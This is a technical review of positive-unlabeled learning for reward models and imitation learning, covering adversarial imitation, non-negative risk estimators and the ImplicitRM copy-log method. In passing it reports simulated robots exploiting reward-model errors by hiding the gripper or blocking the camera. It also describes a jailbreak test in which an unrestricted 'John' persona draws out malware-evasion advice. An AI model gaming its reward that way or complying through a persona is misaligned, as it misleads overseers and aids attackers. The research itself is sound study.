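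The classifier compares demonstrations with attempts, much as the ecologists compare sightings with background sites. If the demonstrations are a fair sample of successes and the classifier is trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and attempts, r equals π and the score is 1/(1 + π/p(x)). An unmistakable success then scores 0.91 when 10% of attempts succeed and 0.53 when 90% do, while an unmistakable failure scores 0. Marking good attempts as negatives therefore lowers their scores, but with unlimited data it wouldn't put them below failures. The damage is worse when demonstrations are few or differ from good attempts in ways unrelated to the task.

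### Good attempts marked as failures

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues describe how this damage develops. Early in training, the classifier can recognize a demonstration because the block is in the air. Once the robot also lifts the block, the classifier can only distinguish the robot's attempts from demonstrations by using irrelevant cues, such as the lighting or the positions of other objects. The robot often can't affect these cues, so it can't learn from a reward based on them.

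In one experiment, a simulated arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The classifier memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. The arm earned about 30 points out of 200, compared with about 165 without the extra blocks. It did much better when its practice attempts started from the same positions as the demonstrations. The classifier scored the original demonstrations near 1, but it scored 25 new ones that were kept out of training below 0.5, as if the robot had made them.

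The remedy uses the first 10 images of each episode, before the arm has done anything useful. If the classifier can tell demonstrations from attempts using only these images, it must be relying on irrelevant cues, so training reduces its reliance on them. With this change, the arm scored about 180 points despite the extra blocks.

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much of the problem comes from treating successful attempts as negatives. They used BabyAI, a simple grid world where an agent follows written instructions, such as going to a yellow key. In one version, they used the true outcomes to remove successful attempts from the classifier's negatives, but never gave those outcomes to the agent as rewards. The table shows success rates with the smallest demonstration sets, which had roughly 2,000 to 5,500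 demonstrations each.

| Training method | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial imitation | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| Successes removed from the negatives | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Attempts paired with wrong instructions | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Ordinary adversarial imitation reached 98.7% on the first task when given 64 times as many demonstrations, so the mislabeled successes do the most harm when demonstrations are scarce.

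The method in the last row doesn't need true outcomes. It pairs each attempt with an instruction the agent wasn't following, so the attempt almost certainly failed at that instruction. A second classifier learns to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones.

Another version also takes its negatives from the demonstrations, so a demonstration of fetching a key becomes a negative example for fetching a ball. This resembles a target-group background, because positives and negatives come from the same source and share its irrelevant cues. But the classifier isn't trained on the agent's own attempts, so the agent can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. On the hardest task with the full set of demonstrations, this version succeeded 53.1% of the time without the second classifier, compared with 94.9% for ordinary adversarial imitation.

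*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that an agent performs badly for most of its training, so most of the negative labels on its attempts are correct. This is a fair defense of the method early in training, but wrong labels accumulate as the agent becomes reliable.

### Treating attempts as a mixture

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, proposed leaving the attempts unlabeled. Their classifier tries to separate successes from failures instead of demonstrations from attempts. As before, let L1 be the penalty for the classifier's score if x is a success and L0 the penalty if it is a failure. If every label were known, the classifier would minimize the average penalty, or risk:

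risk = π · (average L1 over successes) + (1 − π) · (average L0 over failures).

The demonstrations can stand in for the successes, but there are no known failures. However, the attempts are a mixture of the two, in proportions π and 1 − π, so

average L0 over attempts = π · (average L0 over successes) + (1 − π) · (average L0 over failures).

Rearranging this, and again using demonstrations for successes, gives the missing term:

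(1 − π) · (average L0 over failures) = (average L0 over attempts) − π · (average L0 over demonstrations).

Substituting it into the first line gives the positive-unlabeled risk, which a developer can compute without any known failures:

risk = π · (average L1 over demonstrations) + (average L0 over attempts) − π · (average L0 over demonstrations).

Saito's weighting for recommenders gives the same result if e(x) is constant across wanted items, and its negative weights have the same effect as the subtracted term.

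Suppose a classifier accepts 35% of attempts and 90% of demonstrations. If π, the share of attempts that succeed, is 0.3, accepted successes make up 0.3 × 90% = 27% of all attempts. The other 8% must be accepted failures, and since failures are 70% of attempts, the classifier accepts about 11% of them. If π = 0.5, accepted successes would make up 45% of attempts, which is more than the classifier accepts. The implied share of failures that it accepts is (35% − 45%)/0.5 = −20%, which is impossible.

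Two mistakes could cause this. The assumed π may be too high, since these acceptance rates allow at most 35/90, or 39%. Or the classifier may have memorized the demonstrations, so that it accepts 90% of them but a smaller share of new successes. If it accepts only 60% of new successes, π could be 0.5, and the classifier would be accepting 10% of failures.

Training makes the second mistake likely, because a flexible classifier can keep lowering the risk by pushing the implied penalty on failures below zero. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated this with a neural network that had to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 known even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The risk on the training data fell below zero, while the risk on new digits ended up higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on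 100 even and 50 odd digits. Their solution was to stop the estimated penalty on failures from going below zero:

risk = π · (average L1 over demonstrations) + max(0, (average L0 over attempts) − π · (average L0 over demonstrations)).

When the second term falls below zero for a batch of training data, their program takes a step in the opposite direction to raise it again. Xu and Denil adopted this non-negative risk, with an option to let the term fall below zero by a set tolerance. Their formula for the logistic loss appears to swap demonstrations and attempts inside the maximum, so the general form is safer to implement.

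With the floor at zero, π also acts somewhat like a quota. If π is 0.5, a classifier that accepts 90% of demonstrations gains nothing by accepting fewer than 45% of attempts. The floor provides no check on whether that quota is right, and, as with the species maps, π has to come from outside the data.

An incorrect π has a simple effect when data are unlimited. Under the logarithmic loss without the floor, the best score for x is

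score = (assumed π / true π) · p(x), up to a maximum of 1.

Underestimating the success rate lowers the scores but preserves the ranking of attempts. For example, if half of attempts succeed but the developer assumes a fifth do, an attempt that is certain to be a success scores only 0.4. Overestimating the rate removes the differences among the better attempts. If the developer assumes 90% in the same case, every attempt with at least a 56% chance of being a success scores 1.

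Kiryo and colleagues found that underestimating π did more harm than overestimating it. They tried values from 20% below the true π to 20% above it on four datasets, and on a set of photographs the highest value did best. They suggest that a larger π makes the floor apply more often, which reduces memorization.

### Walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested their method on three simulated tasks. Their classifiers took only images as input, while the policies received exact positions so that differences in performance would come from the rewards. An expert policy trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations.

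| Task | Demonstrations | π | Adversarial imitation | With non-negative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.25 | Near expert | Near expert |
| Lifting a toy banana | 50 | 0.5 | Slower and less successful | Near expert |
| Stacking two blocks | 200 | 0.7 | Classifier overfits after 10 million steps | Much better, but below expert |

The adversarial baseline in the table used randomly distorted images to discourage memorization. Without the distortions, it failed at lifting from the start. The researchers tested the lifting classifiers on demonstrations kept out of training. The ordinary classifier increasingly rejected them as the robot improved, while the one with the non-negative risk kept accepting them. Both classifiers correctly rejected known failures.

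The results depended on π. For lifting, 0.5 worked best. Lower values led the classifier to label everything a failure, and higher values led it to label everything a success, as the formula above predicts. Xu and Denil chose π for each task by searching over values. This search requires another way to judge the finished policy, which is easy in a simulator but may not be possible elsewhere.

They also report that by the end of training, the lifting classifier's scores for the robot's attempts matched the assumed π of 0.5. This is weak evidence that π was right, because when the floor isn't active, the formula makes the average score equal the assumed π regardless of how many attempts really succeed.

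Xu and Denil kept π fixed, although they acknowledged that it should rise as the robot improves. If the true share of successful attempts rises from 0.1 to 0.8 during training, a fixed π of 0.5 is five times too high at first, and later gives an attempt that is certainly a success a score of only 0.63. For future work, they suggested changing π on a schedule or keeping a running estimate of it.

They also used the same risk to limit the damage from a reward model's errors. The reward model had learned from images labeled with their true reward, and the robot found ways to exploit its errors. In the lifting task, the robot got a high reward after dropping the banana, because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, it blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

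Xu and Denil trained a classifier with the labeled images as positives and the robot's own experience as unlabeled data. If the classifier classified an image as too unlike the labeled ones, the program set the reward to zero. Robots trained this way did about as well at lifting as those trained on the true reward. A common safeguard, using the lowest prediction from several reward models, did worse. A chatbot trained with such a classifier would get no reward for unfamiliar kinds of answers, including good ones.

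### Learning from a fixed log of attempts

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) trains policies from stored episodes alone, because practice on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous. The method trains a reward model on demonstrations and unlabeled episodes, uses it to score every stored image, and trains a policy on the scored data. The policy learns to copy a stored action only if that action seems better than the one the policy would take. To discourage memorization, the method trains the reward model on half of the unlabeled episodes and the policy on all of them.

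They tested this on four tasks with a simulated arm, using 8,000 episodes for each. The table gives the average points per episode, out of a maximum of 400, for two of the tasks.

| Method | Slide | Stack a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Copying all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Reward model with unlabeled episodes as negatives | 173 | 232 |
| Reward model with positive-unlabeled risk | 214 | 257 |
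| True reward | 312 | 300 |

Using the positive-unlabeled risk added about 25 to 40 points over treating unlabeled episodes as negatives. When the researchers doubled a walking-task dataset by adding episodes from poor policies, the method's score went from 829 to 836, while the score of a policy that copied all episodes fell from 396 to 248.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues fixed π at 0.5 for every task and used no floor. They say that about 25% of the arm's episodes succeeded, but they chose each successful episode as a demonstration with a probability of 1 in 16 and got 161 to 298 demonstrations per task, which suggests success rates of 32% to 60%. Either way, the results show that a policy can learn from a rough value of π, perhaps because it only has to rank one action above another. A developer who needs the actual success rate couldn't rely on such a value.

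### When demonstrations are not a fair sample of successes

The derivation replaced successes with demonstrations, which is valid only if people record all kinds of success at the same rate. That is, e(x) must equal a constant, c, for every x that can be a success. Machine learning researchers call this assumption "selected completely at random", and *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes it as both the most widely used and the most restrictive constraint on such data. Ecologists need the same condition when they compare sightings with a uniform background, and *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) names presence-only records as one of the problems it applies to.

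The experiment with stored episodes satisfied this assumption because the researchers drew the demonstrations at random from the successes. People who demonstrate a task rarely provide a random sample. They may show only the fastest method, begin from convenient positions, or work on a day when the robot's gripper is less scratched. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives an example from customer records, where highly active users are more likely to leave a positive label than less active ones.

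*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that the recorded positives then follow the distribution of all positives multiplied by e(x)/c, where c is now the average propensity. Substituting this distribution into the derivation, with π correct, gives a score of p(x) · e(x)/c. Suppose a robot's successful attempts approach a block equally often from the left and from the right, but 90% of the demonstrations approach from the left. Then e(x)/c is 1.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right. An attempt from the right that is certain to succeed scores only 0.2, so the robot will learn to approach from the left, which does no harm until something blocks that side.

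Xu and Denil tested one such mismatch by changing the shape of the irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the robot's practice, so that a classifier could recognize every demonstration by its background. Training with the non-negative risk still outperformed adversarial imitation, probably because the quota forces the classifier to accept some attempts, and those that resemble the demonstrations in other ways are the easiest to accept. This helps when all the demonstrations share the same irrelevant cue, but it wouldn't make up for a kind of success missing from the demonstrations.

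Some methods try to estimate c. Elkan and Noto's 2008 method trains a classifier to predict which items have a positive record, then averages its predictions over the recorded positives. Under uniform recording, each prediction is c · p(x), so the average equals c only if p(x) is 1 for every recorded positive. Kiryo and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic. If c is 0.1 and p(x) averages 0.8 over the recorded positives, the estimate is 0.08.

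Other methods let e(x) vary but, as with clicks, need a further assumption or extra data to separate it from p(x). *PU classification under Non-SCAR* combines a logistic model with clustering, and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* uses confidence scores as extra data. *PUe* (2023) uses propensity scores from causal inference, much as Saito's method does.

### What researchers have found since 2025

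Positive-unlabeled learning has advanced less than the number of new methods suggests. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods on two sets of photographs and two sets of tabular data. No method did best in every test, and some early, simple methods still performed well. In many papers, researchers had chosen their methods' settings using known negatives, which a developer with positive-only data wouldn't have.

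They also found that researchers had often tested methods on the wrong kind of unlabeled data. Kiryo's derivation needs a background sample, but most tests used only the items left after removing the known positives, which contain a smaller share of positives than a background sample does. Putting the positives back raised the accuracy of Kiryo's method from 82.0% to 85.5% on one set of photographs. The version without the floor rose from 80.2% to 85.9%, so the floor gave no advantage on those photographs after the correction. The best method scored 87.1%, but on a harder division of the same photographs it scored 72.6%, while Kiryo's scored 77.7%. *DexDICE* (2026), a method for training robots from stored data, includes the demonstrations in the unlabeled set from the start.

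The tests used uniformly recorded positives, and *PUe* reached only 77.9% on the first division. Evidently, correcting for bias can reduce accuracy when there is none. Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend choosing settings by how well a model separates held-out positives from unlabeled items, which doesn't require π. But this criterion also depends on uniform recording, and with biased records it can favor the more biased model, as it did for the bird maps.

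Picking out likely negatives from the unlabeled pool is not a safe alternative. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) examined a method that does this during training and found that on most datasets its chosen negatives contained more positives than a random selection would have. Where this problem was worst, the method also tended to fall furthest behind a classifier given the true negatives. *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without extra negatives or an estimate of π, leading methods fell 14 percentage points short of full supervision on a harder set of photographs. It proposes a method that needs neither.

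Robotics researchers still use adversarial imitation and struggle to keep it stable. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better ways to turn the classifier's score into a reward. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) found that a classifier trained on expert demonstrations and others of unknown quality was unstable early in training. It added a term that pulls the classifier's scores toward the expected ratio of the two kinds of demonstrations.

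Demonstrations can also be wrong, which breaks the assumption that every recorded positive is a true one. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tested an earlier method that tries to identify the good demonstrations in a mixed set and assumes that most of them are good. That method's classifier became unreliable when at least half were poor. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) trains on plain-language labels that can describe what is wrong with a demonstration, so it doesn't have to infer quality from the mixture.

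## A reward model trained on simulated copy events

Chatbot copy logs violate the main assumption of positive-unlabeled learning, because some wanted answers are much more likely than others to leave a record. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this difference, but the developer must know the recording propensity e(x). ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is meant to avoid both problems by estimating p(x) and e(x) together from a log of answers and copies.

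### Dividing a silent answer among three groups

ImplicitRM starts from y = w · a. A language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, which two small neural networks read. The preference network produces p̂, an estimate of p(x), and the propensity network produces ê, an estimate of e(x). The method assumes that wanting an answer and being ready to act on it are independent for any given x, so its predicted chance of a copy is p̂ · ê.

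ImplicitRM uses Bayes' rule to divide each silent answer among the three groups it could belong to. A user is "active" if a = 1 and "passive" if a = 0. The last column shows the weights for an answer with p̂ = 0.8 and ê = 0.25.

| Group | Weight for a silent answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted but not acted on | p̂(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê) | 0.75 |
| Unwanted, user active | (1 − p̂)ê / (1 − p̂ê) | 0.06 |
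| Unwanted, user passive | (1 − p̂)(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê) | 0.19 |

The denominator is the chance of silence, here 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8. Training repeats four steps on one batch of answers after another:

1. The networks estimate p̂ and ê for every answer in the batch.
2. The program calculates the group weights and holds them fixed.
3. The preference network trains on each answer as a mixture of yes and no. The silent answer in the table counts as 0.75 of a yes and 0.25 of a no.
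4. The propensity network trains in the same way on whether the user was active. The same silent answer counts as 0.06 active and 0.94 passive.

Both networks have a target of 1 for copied answers. If users copy 20% of answers like the one in the table, the preference network's average target is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and the propensity network's is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Both networks already output these values, so further training doesn't change them.

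Wang and colleagues adapted the four-group method from *Reasoning the Causes of Implicit Feedback for Debiased Recommendation* (Lin et al., 2024), which developed it for recommenders. Its main advantage is low variance, because the weights always lie between 0 and 1. Lin et al. prove that the coefficient that measured variance for recommenders is then at most 0.25, compared with 5.6 for inverse-propensity weighting in the earlier example where one wanted item in ten left a record. But the variance is low partly because the label for a silent answer comes from the model's own current estimates, so if these are wrong, the labels will be wrong too.

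### A theorem that needs the right weights in advance

Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased if the group weights equal the true probabilities. On average, it is then the loss that a developer would minimize if w were known for every answer. The proof averages the chance that users want x over copied and silent answers:

p(x)e(x) · 1 + (1 − p(x)e(x)) · p(x)(1 − e(x)) / (1 − p(x)e(x)) = p(x).

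This is correct, but the true weights depend on p(x), which the reward model is supposed to learn. The theorem is useful in practice only if training can get from wrong weights to the right ones.

Nothing in the log makes that happen. ImplicitRM chooses the estimates that make the recorded copies and silences most probable, and this probability depends only on the product p̂ê. An answer with p̂ = 0.25 and ê = 0.8 has the same 20% chance of a copy as one with p̂ = 0.8 and ê = 0.25. With the estimates swapped, a silent answer counts as only 0.06 of a yes instead of 0.75. The average targets are then 0.25 for preference and 0.8 for propensity, so training doesn't change the swapped pair either. The same is true of 0.4 and 0.5, or any other pair with a product of 0.2. From a copy rate of 20%, we can infer only that p(x) is between 0.2 and 1.

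Ecologists face a milder version of this problem when they estimate a species' prevalence from sightings and a background sample. If survey effort is even, only one constant is unknown for the whole map, so they can still rank locations. In a copy log, each kind of answer has its own unknown constant, so the log alone can't be used to rank the answers.

Where training ends depends on where it starts. Suppose that each kind of answer has its own p̂ and ê, that users copy a share s of such answers, and that each update moves both estimates to their average targets. Some algebra gives

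1 − new p̂ = (1 − p̂) · (1 − s) / (1 − p̂ê)

1 − new ê = (1 − ê) · (1 − s) / (1 − p̂ê).

Each update multiplies 1 − p̂ and 1 − ê by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. The table shows three starting points for answers that users copy 20% of the time.

| Starting p̂ and ê | Final p̂ and ê | Predicted copy rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.85 and 0.24 | 20% |
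| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.24 and 0.85 | 20% |

If the two estimates start out equal, both end at the square root of the copy rate. In the chatbot example, users want 60% of the answers of each kind, but copy 10.8% of all factual answers and 1.2% of all conversational ones. From an equal start, p̂ would end at 0.33 for factual answers and 0.11 for conversational ones. The reward model would therefore rate factual answers three times as high, which is still wrong but closer than the nine-to-one ratio in the raw copy rates. Real networks share their parameters across answers and move in small steps, so they won't follow these equations exactly, but nothing in the log would push both values toward 0.60.

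### Looking for something that breaks the tie

Lin et al. state a lemma that training moves the weights toward the true ones. The swapped pair is a counterexample because it fits the log as well as the true pair does. In practice, they rely on more than the lemma, saying that the exposure model should differ from the preference model and include prior knowledge about exposure, and they offer two versions of such a model.

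One version gives each item a single exposure value for all users, so the model must attribute any difference in how likely users are to click an item to taste. An item that everyone clicks often could still be either better or more widely seen. The other version lets exposure vary among users but penalizes estimates that are far from the square root of the item's relative popularity. This penalty resolves the ambiguity by assuming that exposure is related to popularity, which has the same weaknesses as any popularity-based propensity.

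Wang and colleagues report no equivalent for ImplicitRM. Its two networks are the same type and take the same inputs. The researchers add a small constant to the weights for numerical stability, and it affects p̂ and ê in the same way. By the same algebra, this constant would slowly pull the two estimates toward each other, regardless of the true values.

Their outline of the algorithm lists the action indicator a as an input, but none of the steps uses it. This is probably a slip, since they say elsewhere that the loss can be computed from the answers and the recorded feedback. If the program did use a, it would matter a great deal, because a silent answer with a = 1 must be unwanted. The log would then contain known negatives, which real copy logs lack.

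### Turning rated answers into a copy log

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which every answer already has a rating.

| Dataset | Size | Rating used for w |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | About 37,000 prompt-answer pairs | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts | Overall score from GPT-4, 1 to 10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Over 30,000 dialogues | Severity of harm, 0 to 3 |

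The researchers split each rating at its median to label answers as wanted or unwanted, then simulated the users' actions, a. For a wanted answer, a was always 1, and for an unwanted one it was 1 half the time. They then hid or restored positives at random until a chosen share of the wanted answers, α, had a recorded copy. The test answers kept their true labels.

The value of a for unwanted answers doesn't affect the log, because an unwanted answer is never copied. Random hiding gives every wanted answer the same chance of being recorded, so e(x) = α throughout. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) classifies this case as learning without selection bias. But selection bias is one of the two problems ImplicitRM is designed to solve, and the simulation does not reproduce the gap between factual questions and open conversation. A harder test was possible,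 since Lin et al. had already simulated film clicks with exposure that varied among user-item pairs. Their method predicted both preference and exposure better than earlier methods, and its lead grew as exposure became more uneven.

The main measure was R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the scores explain. It is 1 for perfect scores, 0 for a model that gives every answer the average label, and negative for a model that does worse than that.

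| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as a no | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Non-negative positive-unlabeled risk | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| LaGAM (positive-unlabeled learning) | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| SelectMix (training with mislabeled data) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

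ImplicitRM had the highest R² on every dataset, but it led the best rival by only 0.03 to 0.05. On each dataset, at least one other method had a lower mean absolute error. Wang and colleagues also report a root-mean-square error of 0.29 for ImplicitRM on HelpSteer, which doesn't fit its R² of 0.31. Based on the other methods' figures for the same test answers, an R² of 0.31 should correspond to an error of about 0.39.

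Both networks were built on an existing reward model, which had probably already learned a good deal about human preferences. ImplicitRM also worked with ordinary language models, so this earlier learning doesn't explain the gains. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised R² from 0.48 to 0.75 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and from 0.61 to 0.81 with the 32-billion-parameter version. The smaller model trained with ImplicitRM therefore did better than one four times its size trained by counting silence as a no. Removing either of two components from ImplicitRM lowered R² on all three datasets.

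All the methods improved as α rose from 0.1 to 0.9, because fewer of the answers users wanted went uncopied. The differences between methods also shrank. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over treating every uncopied answer as unwanted fell from about 0.65 to 0.10.

### A perfect ranking with an R² near zero

Much of that lead may reflect the scale of the scores rather than their order. Because e(x) is constant in the simulation, even a reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a rejection would rank the answers correctly given enough data. But its scores would be too low, which would greatly reduce its R².

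Suppose users want half of all answers, and a reward model can identify those answers perfectly. If users copy 30% of the answers they want, a model that predicts copies will score the wanted answers 0.3 and the unwanted ones 0. This ranking has no errors, but its R² is 0.02. Training from an equal start would end at the square root of each score, which raises R² to 0.59 without changing the order of any two answers.

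| Share of wanted answers copied (α) | R² of the copy rate | R² of its square root | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The last column falls much as ImplicitRM's lead on UltraFeedback does. This shows that a method could produce such results without separating preference from propensity, though it doesn't prove that ImplicitRM learned square roots. On a real log, where e(x) varies, a reward model that learned square roots would still score factual answers higher than conversational replies that users welcomed equally.

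Scale can't explain all of the results. The non-negative positive-unlabeled risk also corrects the scale if the developer supplies the right prevalence, but ImplicitRM still scored higher, possibly because it works better with limited data. When users want two similar answers but copy only one, a model that treats uncopied answers as unwanted is trained on contradictory labels, and a flexible network may memorize which answer users happened to copy. ImplicitRM gives the uncopied answer a partly positive label, so the labels conflict less. The strong results of SelectMix, which was built for mislabeled data in general, fit this explanation.

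### Training policies on the simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues also used their PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two chatbots, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used group relative policy optimization, in which the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm then rewards each answer by how far its score is above or below the group's average, relative to the spread of the group's scores.

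Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged whether the chatbots' responses to three sets of test prompts were safe. The table gives the larger chatbot's scores as percentages.

| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as a no | 83.8 | 90.1 | 76.5 |
| SelectMix | 90.3 | 94.4 | 84.1 |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6 | 97.1 | 88.3 |

The smaller chatbot improved by 6 to 9 percentage points when ImplicitRM replaced the reward model that counted silence as a no. In one test, a user asked for a way to hide malicious software from antivirus programs and told the chatbot to also answer as "John", an imaginary model without restrictions. Chatbots trained with the other two reward models in the table refused as themselves but then gave advice as John, while the one trained with ImplicitRM refused in both roles.

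These results are better evidence than R² that the ranking improved. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't affect this training algorithm, because the constant cancels when the algorithm divides by the group's spread. ImplicitRM's advantage here must therefore come from something other than correcting a uniform underestimate.

However, the tests cover only safety. The judge is told to count a firm refusal as safe even if it is curt, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. The comparison also leaves out a reward model trained on the true labels, which would have shown how much the missing negatives still reduce performance.

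The meaning of w is also a problem, because this dataset counts an answer as "wanted" if its severity of harm is low. People who ask a chatbot for malware want working malware, and they would be more likely to copy a harmful answer than a refusal. A reward model trained on real copy events could therefore learn the opposite of what it learned from simulated ones. Separating p(x) from e(x) wouldn't help, since the developer doesn't want to reward what these users truly prefer.

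### When preference and propensity can be separated

Statisticians have found several conditions under which a log determines p(x), at least up to a constant. Each requires an assumption that ImplicitRM doesn't make or a kind of data it doesn't have.

The first option is to assume a shape for both curves. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) call separation "clearly impossible in general", but prove that if p(x) and e(x) are both logistic curves with different parameters, unlimited data will determine the two curves but not which is which. For example, if one curve rises with the accuracy of an answer and the other with how factual the question is, we could recover both curves from the log without being able to tell whether accuracy affects wanting or copying.

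Deciding which curve represents preference requires information from outside the log. Furmańczyk and colleagues assume in their proofs that the preference curve has the larger coefficients overall. A developer might do better by looking at the curves, since accuracy is more plausibly a reason to want an answer than a reason to copy one that is already wanted.

The logistic assumption is as fragile here as it was for estimating prevalence. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) makes the same assumption about both curves and lists the propensity's fixed form as a limitation. The theorem doesn't cover ImplicitRM, because its neural networks can produce almost any curve, including half of a logistic one.

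*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* describes a condition that doesn't require a particular curve. It has two parts:

1. The propensity depends on only some of the features, such as whether a question is factual or conversational.
2. Within each group of items that share a propensity, some items are certain to be positive.

The highest copy rate in each group then equals that group's propensity. If everyone wants the best factual answers and their copy rate is 18%, e(x) is 0.18 for all factual answers. A factual answer with a copy rate of 10.8% must then have p(x) = 0.6. In conversation, a copy rate of 2% for the best responses and 1.2% for another response would also give that response p(x) = 0.6.

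The certainty requirement is strict, and estimates are too high when it isn't met. If only 90% of users want even the best factual answers, the highest copy rate is 16.2%, and the same calculation gives 0.67. This error wouldn't affect rankings if it were the same in every group. But if the best conversational answers satisfy only 70% of users, the estimate for typical conversational answers is 0.86, and the reward model will wrongly score them higher than typical factual answers.

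Another approach is to observe the same item under more than one condition. In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) study search engines, where the chance of a click is a document's relevance multiplied by the chance that the user looks at it. They assume that the chance of looking depends only on "bias factors" such as the document's position on the page. To test whether relevance can be recovered, they draw a graph with one point for each bias factor and connect two points if the same document has appeared under both. They prove that the data determine relevance up to a constant if and only if the graph is connected.

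The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot whose users find copying easier on a computer than on a phone. Suppose answer A has a copy rate of 12% on computers and 3% on phones. If equal shares of both groups want it, those who do are four times as likely to copy it on a computer. Answer B has appeared only on phones, where its copy rate is 4%. Its rate on computers would have been 16%, so users want it a third more often than A. Without an answer that appeared on both devices, the developer couldn't compare answers seen only on phones with those seen only on computers.

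*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) gives an example in which nothing links two pairs of items, even though every click probability is known. Items A and B trade places in the top two positions of a list, and C and D trade places in the bottom two. If a user always looks at the top position, the click rates show that A has a relevance of 0.9 and B of 0.8, and that C is twice as relevant as D. But C's relevance could be anything from 0.4 to 1, so C could be more or less relevant than A. One more list with C or D in a top position would show which is more relevant.

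Chen and colleagues point out that adding more bias factors makes a disconnected graph more likely, and they found the problem in TianGong-ST, a real dataset. In the extreme case, every item has its own bias factor. A model can then fit the data perfectly by giving all items the same relevance and attributing every difference in clicks to the bias factors. ImplicitRM is an example of this extreme case because its propensity network reads the whole prompt and answer, so each distinct text can have its own e(x).

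One remedy is to merge similar bias factors and assume they have the same effect. For a chatbot, this could mean letting the propensity depend only on the type of question and the device. The estimates would then be wrong to the extent that the wording of an answer also affects copying, as it does when users are more likely to copy code than prose.

The last option is to record *a* separately. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (2023) starts with a guess at p(x), uses it to fill in the missing labels, trains a new estimate and repeats. This is close to what ImplicitRM does, except that a second set of records shows which items users were exposed to, so the propensity can be estimated from those records rather than inferred from the copies.

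With this extra information, the repeated updates do approach the truth. In the example with a 20% copy rate, if the developer knows that e(x) is 0.25, keeps it fixed, and starts from p̂ = 0.5, the update equation gives 0.54, then 0.58, and eventually 0.8. The method still requires that exposure be independent of preference among items with the same x.

### Tests on real conversations

Nobody appears to have published a test of ImplicitRM on a real copy log. Six of its developers work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company that supplied the computing power, but they used only public datasets. Two other projects from 2026 used feedback from real users, though neither was limited to positive signals.

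*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' follow-up messages in real chats. A language model sorts these messages into categories that include clear satisfaction and dissatisfaction, so the data contain negatives. Many messages show no attitude, such as when a user moves on to another question. For these, the instructions allow the language model to judge the answer itself and label it positive if it is good or negative if it is poor, so some labels reflect the model's opinion rather than the user's.

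Chang and colleagues tracked how paid workers read chatbot answers and trained reward models on the workers' stated preferences. Models given only the question and the answers reached an accuracy of about 0.55, and larger models did no better. Signals from the mouse and the reader's head position carried more weight in their final model than answer length, which is often the most important feature in ordinary reward models.

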